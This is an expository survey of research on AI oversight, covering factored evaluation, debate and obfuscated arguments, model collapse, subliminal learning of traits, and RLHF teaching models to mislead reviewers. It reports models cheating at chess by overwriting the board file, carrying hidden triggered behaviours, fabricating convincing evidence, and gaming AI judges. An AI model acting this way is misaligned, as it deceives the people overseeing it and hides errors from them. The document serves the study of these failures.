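The research organisation Ought tested divided work with people instead of models. In its earlier experiments, people broke tasks down and solved the pieces. Ought then switched to dividing up the evaluation of an expert's completed work, which is closer to what an overseer in a chain would have to do.

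For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert. For each review, one expert made a clearly true or clearly false claim and supported it with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. Judges who had not read the review then saw a single step each. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations, and others estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. The argument passed only if every step passed.

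Judges who saw a bare claim with no argument did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data, and with another reasonable setting only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The two-level arguments also did not clearly outperform one-level arguments, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that adding more levels would help.

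The individual failures are more instructive than the scores. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the words "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer had used to describe immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, because one character was a college graduate, but the clues were scattered and no short quotation would have corrected the impression.

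The conclusion of another argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history. Judges missed the gap between the subclaims and the conclusion, and the expert assigned to rebut the argument could not point it out with a quotation, because the review had no sentence about what was missing. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under a laxer setting and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight.

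Lost context also led judges to reject true claims. A review may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. No quotation from those paragraphs proves that the film is avant-garde, so a judge who sees only quotations will reject the claim.

A designer may deliberately show each helper only a small piece of an input to protect it from harmful or misleading content. One winning entry in Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a contest for the best criticism of his approach, discussed this idea and argued that the system as a whole could still go wrong on such an input. The entry credited William Saunders with the further point that dividing the input may make it harder for the system to detect the problem. For example, a report may be misleading as a whole even if each paragraph looks harmless.

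Some kinds of thinking may also be impossible to divide. In an exchange published by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how copies of an agent that each run for one day could together do something that takes more than a day to learn. A student who has spent a year on a subject may see a problem differently from a thousand beginners with good notes. According to another reply to Christiano's contest, people do not know how they arrive at new ideas, so they cannot write down the subquestions.

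### Summaries of summaries

The largest early test with a language model was OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued level by level until one summary covered the book. People trained the model at each level by writing summaries or choosing the better of two. They did not have to read the book, which would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive.

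For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen, and paid people to read them and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for a little over 5% of its summaries. On average, its summaries were much worse than those people wrote. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulated as the model summarized its own summaries.

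For example, in one passage of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. At the next level, raters compared each new summary with the summaries it was based on, without consulting the book, so a summary that faithfully repeated the proposal would have deserved a good rating. Wu and colleagues suggest that raters could check the original text when something seems contradictory or confusing, but a marriage proposal in this novel doesn't seem contradictory or confusing.

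Information can be lost without a mistake at any level. If an author builds up resentment between two characters through small details, each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, and the final summary will then miss a main theme of the book. Other details reach the final summary without the context that explained them. One model's summary of Barack Obama's memoir abruptly introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, then moves on to American policy in the Middle East.

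The tree of summaries does make some errors easier to trace, because a reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can follow it down to the original passage. Readers can't trace an omission this way because there is no statement to follow.

### Longer tasks with newer models

These experiments are now mostly out of date as measures of what models can do. The GPT-3 models that Wu and colleagues used could take in only 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text, while current models can read a whole novel at once. Models that accept longer inputs can handle larger tasks without dividing them, but a large codebase or a year of research records can still be too much for one model to consider properly.

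More recent work has shown that voting can prevent errors even in very long tasks when each step is easy to check. According to *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, an online note about such methods, a system called MAKER had language models carry out a task of over a million steps without an error by voting on independent answers. This is less surprising than it sounds, because if seven independent helpers each err 1% of the time, their majority is wrong about once in three million votes.

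The note stresses that MAKER could rely on deterministic checks. It argues that weaker checks can also work if they accept right answers more often than wrong ones and do not all fail together, which is hard to ensure when the checkers are copies of one model. Voting on steps also does not fix a bad division of the task, so a team could carry out a million steps perfectly while following the wrong plan.

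### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Dividing an argument into parts should make it easier to check. If the conclusion is wrong, one of the parts must be wrong, and a checker can trace the error through smaller and smaller parts until it is obvious. Debate between AI systems relies on this idea. Two debaters narrow their disagreement to a single point that a human judge can settle.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that this often fails. In its experiments, people debated physics questions in front of human judges, with one debater arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The dishonest debaters learned to build what the paper called obfuscated arguments, which both sides knew were wrong although neither could say where the error was.

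A simple example uses RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. A quick test proves it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose a debater claims it is prime and divides the argument into a thousand parts, each stating that the number has no prime factor in a certain range. Because RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, at least 998 of these statements are true. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but would have to factor the number to say which part is wrong. A judge who checks one part at random will almost certainly find no error.

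Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, the debater picks a plausible subclaim that would support the answer and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for it, builds on it, and repeats. After enough rounds, the argument contains some false claims, and the debater doesn't know which ones.

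The debaters in these experiments were trying to win, but a team of honest helpers could end up with the same kind of argument by accepting one plausible subclaim after another, without any of them knowing about the flaw. The problem is therefore relevant to failures of helpfulness as well as to deception. Barnes and Christiano expected it to limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

Judges cannot reject every long argument, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. In the experiments, two honest arguments had grown to around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the conclusion. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

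*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that if debaters wrote out every step for a human to check, the argument may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning was short. Similarly, an expert may make an intuitive judgment in a second that would take a huge amount of writing to justify.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument in two cases, when it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw or robust enough that a few flaws would not matter. They thought many important decisions fit neither description.

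### A debate that does not require finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the second debater no longer has to locate the error. The first debater, the prover, answers the question and divides the argument into subclaims. The second, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim, and in the last round a human decides. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimate's error if it chose the right direction, and loses points if it didn't.

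Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that one is false and give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time. On average the prover gains nothing, so the estimator can reject the conclusion without finding the flaw.

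Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists for any prover and needs only moderately more computation than the prover does. For an honest prover to win as well, the argument has to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be no more than

$$\rho\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\rho$ should be small. Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are, so a 1% chance of error in each study puts the conclusion at no more than a 4% risk. In an argument of 100 steps that all have to be right, $\rho$ is 100 and the same chance of error could overturn the conclusion every time.

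If an honest prover can offer only unstable arguments for a true answer, the estimator can defeat the prover, and the method rejects the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejection the safer choice because the method cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The method may therefore be useless for precise chains of reasoning such as mathematical proofs, for which they suggest software that checks every step.

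The prover also has to be able to answer every subquestion in its argument, which is a strong requirement for research at the edge of what a model can do. The number of subclaims per round has to stay small too, because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

The proof builds the estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers at every step, so developers could not run it. They would have to hope that training finds an equally good estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work. The guarantee also applies only on average. If training reaches the right equilibrium, the prover will be correct on almost all questions, but the guarantee does not identify which answers are wrong.

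The theorem had to be corrected because an earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong. Three researchers, now among the paper's authors, found and fixed the error.

Even the corrected theorem assumes that the human verdict in the last round is correct. If people systematically misjudge the small questions, both debaters learn to predict the misjudgement, and the prover can earn full marks for a wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem, and such systematic misjudgement is what defines a hard-to-supervise task.

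## How one model's faults pass into the next through training

When developers train a model on text that an earlier model wrote, the new model can inherit faults other than wrong answers, even if the text contains no false statements. It may never learn about things that the earlier model stopped mentioning, and it may exaggerate the earlier model's biases. It may even pick up a trait that no reader could find in the text.

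### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a collection of text contains a million words, and one unusual word appears in it exactly once. A model learns the frequency of every word perfectly and then writes a million words of its own. The chance that the unusual word never comes up is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10^6}\right)^{10^6} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%.$$

If a word doesn't appear in the text one model generates, a second model trained only on that text cannot learn the word, and neither can any later model in the chain.

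Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast such words disappear. Their result implies that if $s_k$ is the chance that a word seen once is still in use after $k$ rounds, then

$$s_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-s_k}, \qquad s_0 = 1.$$

A word that appeared once at the start has a 63% chance of lasting one round, a 47% chance of lasting two and a 16% chance of lasting ten. For a word that appeared ten times, the chance of lasting ten rounds is 82%. The average count of a word, including words that have disappeared, stays the same. So of a thousand words that each appeared once, about 158 remain after ten rounds, and those appear about six times each. The text is as long as before but contains fewer different words.

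*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of decline model collapse. In its early stage, models lose information about rare cases. In its late stage, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. The main cause is that each model learns from a limited sample. Collapse can also happen because a model is too simple to represent the data or because the training procedure fails to find the best fit.

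Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they trained on a standard set of Wikipedia text. Each model wrote continuations of passages from that text, and the next model trained on the continuations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled text about architecture, while the model nine rounds later produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models lost variety, writing more of the text that the first model would have rated as likely, but they also added errors, writing some text that the first model would never have produced.

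Some of this decline came from how the researchers generated the text. They used beam search, which looks for likely sequences instead of sampling in proportion to the model's probabilities. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that such methods over-represent common text even when the model is perfect.

### What changes when developers keep the original data

In a second version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round, and performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested keeping all the earlier data. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose from round to round when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier data.

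They also proved a version of this for linear models, where the arithmetic is easy to follow. If the data are replaced, every round adds as much error as the first model had, so the tenth model has ten times the error. If the data accumulate, round $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much, because the new mistakes are a shrinking part of a growing collection. The total can then never exceed

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

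times the first model's error. The size of the collection is only part of the reason. If developers discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic set each time, the error grows more slowly, to about 2.9 times the original after ten rounds, but it has no ceiling.

Models can lose rare cases even when their average error is limited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison with a model that generates faces. Even when they kept all the data, later models stopped producing details such as glasses and accessories, although the faces still varied in their main features.

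Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement. Two of them had also worked on the accumulation experiments. Researchers who define collapse as any increase in error can find it in a plot where others see error level off harmlessly. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely for models trained on web text, because existing web data remains available after a model is trained. In the word-sampling example, they estimate that it would take trillions of models for all variety to disappear from a collection as large as the web. They do expect models to lose rare data, but they don't know how much or how quickly. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) relays an argument that languages with little text online could suffer earlier and more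 severely.

That reassuring result applies to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. A chain of models used for alignment could be closer to the bad case. In iterated amplification, the team writes new answers every round, and there is good reason to discard the old ones because a weaker team wrote them. If no person can do the task, there are also no original human answers to mix in.

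*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reports that a model can safely learn from synthetic data alone if the source of those data is stable. This applies to a student model whose teacher learned from human data. Ten models further down the chain, it would apply only if the training data had kept gaining information from outside the chain, such as experimental results or software-checked proofs.

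Ordinary test scores are a poor way to notice the loss. If rare cases make up 0.1% of a test and a model now fails all of them, its score drops by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) therefore separates the quality of a model's samples from their coverage, and tries to forecast the chance that coverage of a chosen rare group will fall below a set level. The developers have to choose the group in advance, and they might think of uncommon languages but forget, for example, unusual requests where an assistant should stop and ask before acting.

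### How a mild preference grows

A model that selects or rewrites its successor's training data can skew that data systematically. Quintin Pope, in a post about supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems, imagines a model that removes "factually implausible" texts from a training set. If the model is slightly biased against a group of people, it will rate hostile texts about them as a little more plausible than friendly ones. The next model learns from the skewed data, becomes more biased, and filters out more of the friendly texts. Pope expects the same to happen with factual beliefs, political attitudes and writing style.

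Suppose half of the texts on a disputed topic favour one side, and the model is 10% more likely to keep those than the others. Each round multiplies the odds by 1.1, so after $n$ rounds the odds are

$$1.1^{\,n} : 1.$$

The favoured side then makes up 52% of the texts after one round, 72% after ten and 87% after twenty. These figures are for a preference that stays the same strength, but in Pope's scenario it gets stronger. If each model instead filtered the original collection with the same 10% preference, the share would stay at 52% however many rounds there were. Keeping the original data helps here too, as long as the newer models don't choose which parts of it to use.

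Bias can grow even without filtering. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares self-training to how a language changes as each generation learns it from the last. A learner interprets what it hears partly through its own expectations, so its own speech leans slightly towards them. If each model's beliefs are 90% data and 10% expectation, only 35% of the original difference between the data and the expectations remains after ten rounds. The paper cites a proof that models' prior biases grow steadily in this way if the models learn approximately like Bayesian reasoners. This drift stops once the text matches the models' expectations, while filtering can continue until one side has disappeared.

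### Experiments on repeated self-training

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether traits grow like this. They gave open models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and then trained each new model on text from its predecessor. A separate model scored the trait's strength out of 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in any round from the fourth on was at least 15 points higher than in the model they first gave it to.

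In most of these experiments, each round started from the same original model, so only the text carried over, and traits mostly held steady or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. When they answered questions, optimism grew in one setting that started from 24 examples but faded almost to nothing with 26. Growth also tended to ruin the model, and one optimistic chain ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

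These results are evidence against the idea that any small bias will keep growing. They are less reassuring about faults that are already serious, because with enough data a trait could persist for at least 20 rounds.

The outcome was different when each round continued training the previous round's model with direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as better than the original model's. Optimism and a mystical style of speech grew round after round, in some runs to an extreme. Most of the optimistic models stayed fairly coherent. Restarting from the original model each round prevented nearly all of this growth.

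The weak point of this experiment is its assumption that someone always prefers the newer answer. People may like a little more flattery and then tire of it, while an AI grader that shares the trait may keep preferring more. In another experiment that used repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that bias rose quickly at first and was largely held back by the fifth round, though the answers also improved less.

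Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied a bias that models already have. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on professional biographies and had it write new ones, which became the training data for the next round. They measured how differently the model recognised the professions of men and women. In the version below, each generated biography began with the opening words of a real one, and each round continued training the previous round's model.

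| Round | Perplexity (lower is better) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Gender gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 16.1 | 42.1 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 13.6 | 42.0 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 39.5 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 35.5 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 33.8 | 20.4 |
| 5 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 19.4 |

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, improved in every round while the gap widened. However, Proskurina and colleagues computed it on each round's own training data. Models write more predictable text than people do, so perplexity measured this way would probably improve even if the model were getting worse.

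The researchers conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. This was true in the first round, when the gap grew by a fifth and the knowledge score hardly changed. By the third round, though, the score had fallen by more than six points, which any developer would notice. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap peaked in the second round and had almost returned to its starting size by the fifth. By then the knowledge score was 24.6, about what guessing would produce.

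The conditions under which traits grew roughly match what developers do. Roe and colleagues write that almost all current training includes a preference stage, and that earlier models help by writing the candidate answers or ranking them. Companies also often update a deployed model on fresh preference data. But as of early 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading model whose developers had started from its predecessor's weights. Traits therefore seem more likely to grow over repeated updates to one model than from one major model to the next.

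Developers can catch this kind of drift fairly easily if they know which trait to measure and keep comparing each new model with the first. Comparing only with the previous model is riskier, because a bias that grows by three points each round would stay under a five-point limit every time, even after it had grown by thirty points in total. For traits that nobody thought to measure, Pope suggests collecting conversations from the old and new models, sorting them by topic, and looking for groups that come mostly from one model. If 90% of the positive statements about geese come from the new model, training has probably made it more likely to produce positive statements about them.

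### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Instead of comparing how the new model behaves, developers could inspect the training data before using them, but inspection can miss some of the traits that pass between models. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a teacher model with some trait writes data unrelated to that trait, and a student model trained on the data acquires the trait anyway.

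Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained the student on 10,000 of the rest. Then they asked the student for its favourite animal. When every conversation in training and testing began with the model's standard opening line, which calls it Qwen, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When the line called it ChatGPT instead, the share reached 97.9%.

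Filtering fails because the data contain no reference to wolves that a filter could remove. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that telling a model to love wolves shifts its internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. On this account, a student with the same internals can match those numbers most easily by making the same shift, which also makes it fond of wolves. In a model with different internals, the same numbers are less likely to correspond to that shift. Consistent with this, researchers couldn't make a model favour some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, by pushing its activity in the matching direction, and a preference for those animals did not pass to students either.

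This fits the main condition that Cloud and colleagues found for transfer, a shared base model. A preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that the effect is strongest with a shared base, but that there is decent evidence of transfer between different models, at least for closely related effects. In one such case, the data held faint traces of the trait, and people and AI judges could often spot them by reading. So the transfers that occur between different models may be the ones a careful filter can catch.

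Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their experiments, it appeared when they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them, but vanished when they trained all the weights. It was strongest when the addition was of medium size. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening line it had seen in training. But Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4.1 models that they trained through OpenAI's public service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. Researchers still disagree about which training settings allow the effect.

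A fondness for wolves would hardly matter in a chain of models, so it matters more what else can pass this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried harder cases in *Beyond Owls*, always with a shared base model.

In one experiment, researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in a list of words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions. They removed anything about spelling or counting and trained a student model on the answers. The student improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. In an earlier version of the test, a control student trained on answers from a model without the letter-counting training did not improve.

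In another case, the teacher played chess against an engine that it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that stored the board. The researchers had pushed the teacher's internal activity towards cheating, and it tried to cheat in every game. Students trained on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. When the researchers instead pushed teachers in random directions, those teachers' students tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

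Some of these results require training the student on more than the teacher's text. In the chess experiment, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave its 32 most likely choices at each position. A harder skill, predicting the output of an arbitrary neural network, transferred only this way. Some outsiders can't get these probabilities, but a company training a chain of its own models can.

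The need for a shared base model is a bigger obstacle to the spread of hidden traits. If each new model is built on a new, more capable base, the traits should mostly not pass to it. If a company instead trains a series of assistants from one base, and lets each write training data for the next, that obstacle is absent. The letter-counting experiment is close to that practice because it used ordinary answers to ordinary instructions. It remains unclear how much would pass when developers train all the weights on data from many sources.

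Because reading the data doesn't help, testing the teacher is probably the better safeguard. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the strength of a teacher's preference is a good predictor of how much of it a student built from the same model will acquire. It is a much less reliable predictor for students trained from a different random start, explaining between 12% and 44% of the variation.

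Developers can also test the student, but they may miss a fault that appears only under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher wrote. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names but never for prompts with men's names or no names, so a test using only those other prompts would have missed the fault.

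## Why errors become harder to notice

The student that answered in French only for women's names had a fault that most tests would miss. Training can reduce both how often a model makes mistakes and what share of them reviewers catch. For example, a model might make 20 mistakes in 100 reports, of which reviewers catch 16. After more training, it makes 8 and reviewers catch 2, so 6 mistakes reach the next step instead of 4. Reviewers who judge the model by the mistakes they catch will see a drop from 16 to 2 and greatly overestimate its improvement.

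### Where approval stops tracking correctness

Bowkis and colleagues, who borrow the distinction from Leike, place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. On fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, reasonable experts may disagree about what a good answer looks like. Developers can still train models on fuzzy tasks that people judge well, such as writing. On hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed, adding reviewers helps little because they tend to make the same mistake.

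In one of many examples from science, 19th-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovers from such errors more reliably than psychology does because its hypotheses are easier to test.

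Errors are harder to notice in alignment research than in work on making models more capable. Researchers who want a more capable model can train one, run a benchmark and adjust. To find out whether a powerful model is safe, they cannot put it somewhere it could do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests.

Developers might train a model on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to a harder one, such as designing new tests. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this training is no better than the existing tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the model learns to predict misleading results. Checking whether the skill has carried over also requires someone to judge the new designs, which people are bad at.

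### Why training favours the errors that reviewers miss

John Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) uses the analogy of a software executive who worries about bugs and starts paying developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on the manager's dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also make the software fail silently instead of reporting errors. The dashboard looks better, but customers are no better off, and over time things probably get worse because nobody can see what needs fixing.

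Training on human feedback has the same structure, and the argument about it goes as follows.

1. Training rewards whatever reviewers approve of.
2. A mistake that reviewers catch costs the model approval, so training makes that kind of mistake rarer.
3. A mistake that reviewers miss earns as much approval as correct work, so training does nothing to remove it.
4. The mistakes that remain are therefore increasingly the ones that reviewers miss.

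A model can mislead the person overseeing it without intending to or being especially clever. Wentworth mentions a neural network that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hold the hand in front of the ball, which looked like grasping to the person watching.

The third premise is the weakest. A model that learns to check its arithmetic because reviewers punish slips will also avoid slips that reviewers would have missed. How much this happens makes a large difference. It also matters a lot whether training only removes visible mistakes or also turns some of them into hidden ones, which the four premises don't cover.

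Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain an obvious mistake, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 2% contain a subtle one, which they catch 10% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training reduces each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, cutting obvious mistakes by 45% and subtle ones by 5%. With each round, subtle mistakes then make up a larger share of those that remain.

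| | All mistakes | Share caught | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% of answers | 77% | 2.8% of answers |
| After five rounds | 2.1% | 30% | 1.4% |
| After five rounds, if a quarter of the obvious mistakes removed become subtle ones | 4.1% | 20% | 3.3% |

In the middle row, the selection argument holds because the remaining mistakes are much harder to see, but training still halves the number that reach the next step. Training does harm only in the last row, where the model makes about a third as many mistakes but a larger number reach the next step.

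This is close to the disagreement between Wentworth and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to the essay. Ngo objected that training on human feedback partly fixes problems and partly hides them, so it could help overall. Wentworth answered that companies will train away visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them, and that alignment researchers add nothing by working on the technique. His answer is about how researchers should spend their time, but it would take an experiment to determine how much the training fixes problems and how much it hides them.

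### An experiment with human judges

Researchers can measure how noticeable errors are only on tasks where someone knows the right answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a hard problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

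For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against two rewards, one that imitated people's ratings of answers and arguments on the same kind of question and one that imitated the votes of Chatbot Arena users. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a similar reward for the programming task, so they watched how reviewers worked. Reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude reward matched the reviewers' verdicts almost as well as the reviewers matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63).

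Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes per question, and programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it. The researchers paid both groups more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
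|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how noticeable errors are separately from how often they occur. In the first row, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance.

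Reviewers who judged programs spent slightly longer on the later ones and wrote more varied tests for them, so a lack of effort does not explain the errors they missed. The later programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied on running tests, and wrong programs often passed every test a reviewer wrote. In one case, the earlier program passed 58% of the full test set and the later one passed 27%, but the earlier one failed the reviewer's first test while the later one looked fine to the reviewer. The later programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers usually look for, such as reading past the end of a list.

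On the reading task, the original model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent. Both versions made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing and included statistics that one reviewer cited as a reason to agree.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actual correctness, the models improved and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

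Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had trained a model to write bad code when it saw a trigger, and a similar probe detected that code almost perfectly. On Wen and colleagues' own model, the probe did little better than guessing. Tools that catch deliberate sabotage may therefore be useless against convincing mistakes.

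These were small models, with seven billion parameters, and are now several generations old. The three-minute limit was also too short for anyone to read a 5,000-token passage properly, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour. The experiment understates how well a careful reviewer would do when checking a single answer, but it seems a fair model of a reviewer who has more work than anyone can read. Wen and colleagues add that developers who spot-check their own models are human too, and could mistake the same false improvement for a real one.

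### What later experiments have added

Training purely for persuasion has a similar effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for shifting people's beliefs behaved worse in several ways, including fabrication. The reward did not distinguish good ways of persuading from bad ones. Some of the fabrication looked like deception and some like ordinary hallucination, where a model states falsehoods without any sign of intent. But when the researchers started from a stronger model, told it which strategies to use, and rewarded the manner of persuasion as well as the outcome, the model behaved better and became more persuasive.

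That fits with other evidence that convincing writing is harmless when the writer has the right answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the model DeepSeek v3 argued for the correct answers while people took a quiz. They went along with it about 92% of the time and scored higher than people who worked alone.

The problem also appears when the judge is an AI system, as it would be at most steps in a chain. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve competition-style maths problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour.

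At first the solver improved. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. This happened sooner with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues could see the turning point because they had the correct answers. On a task without known answers, developers would have seen only the rising reward and could not have known when to stop.

### Checking that makes people more confident in wrong answers

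Reviewers also have their own biases. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that an AI model was right most of the time but not always, which is roughly the position of anyone who reviews a good model's work.

In one study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments did not help overall, but it made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's answers by searching online, and some of them got advice from GPT-4 on how to do this. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. So a reviewer can check an answer, miss the error, and become more confident that the answer is right.

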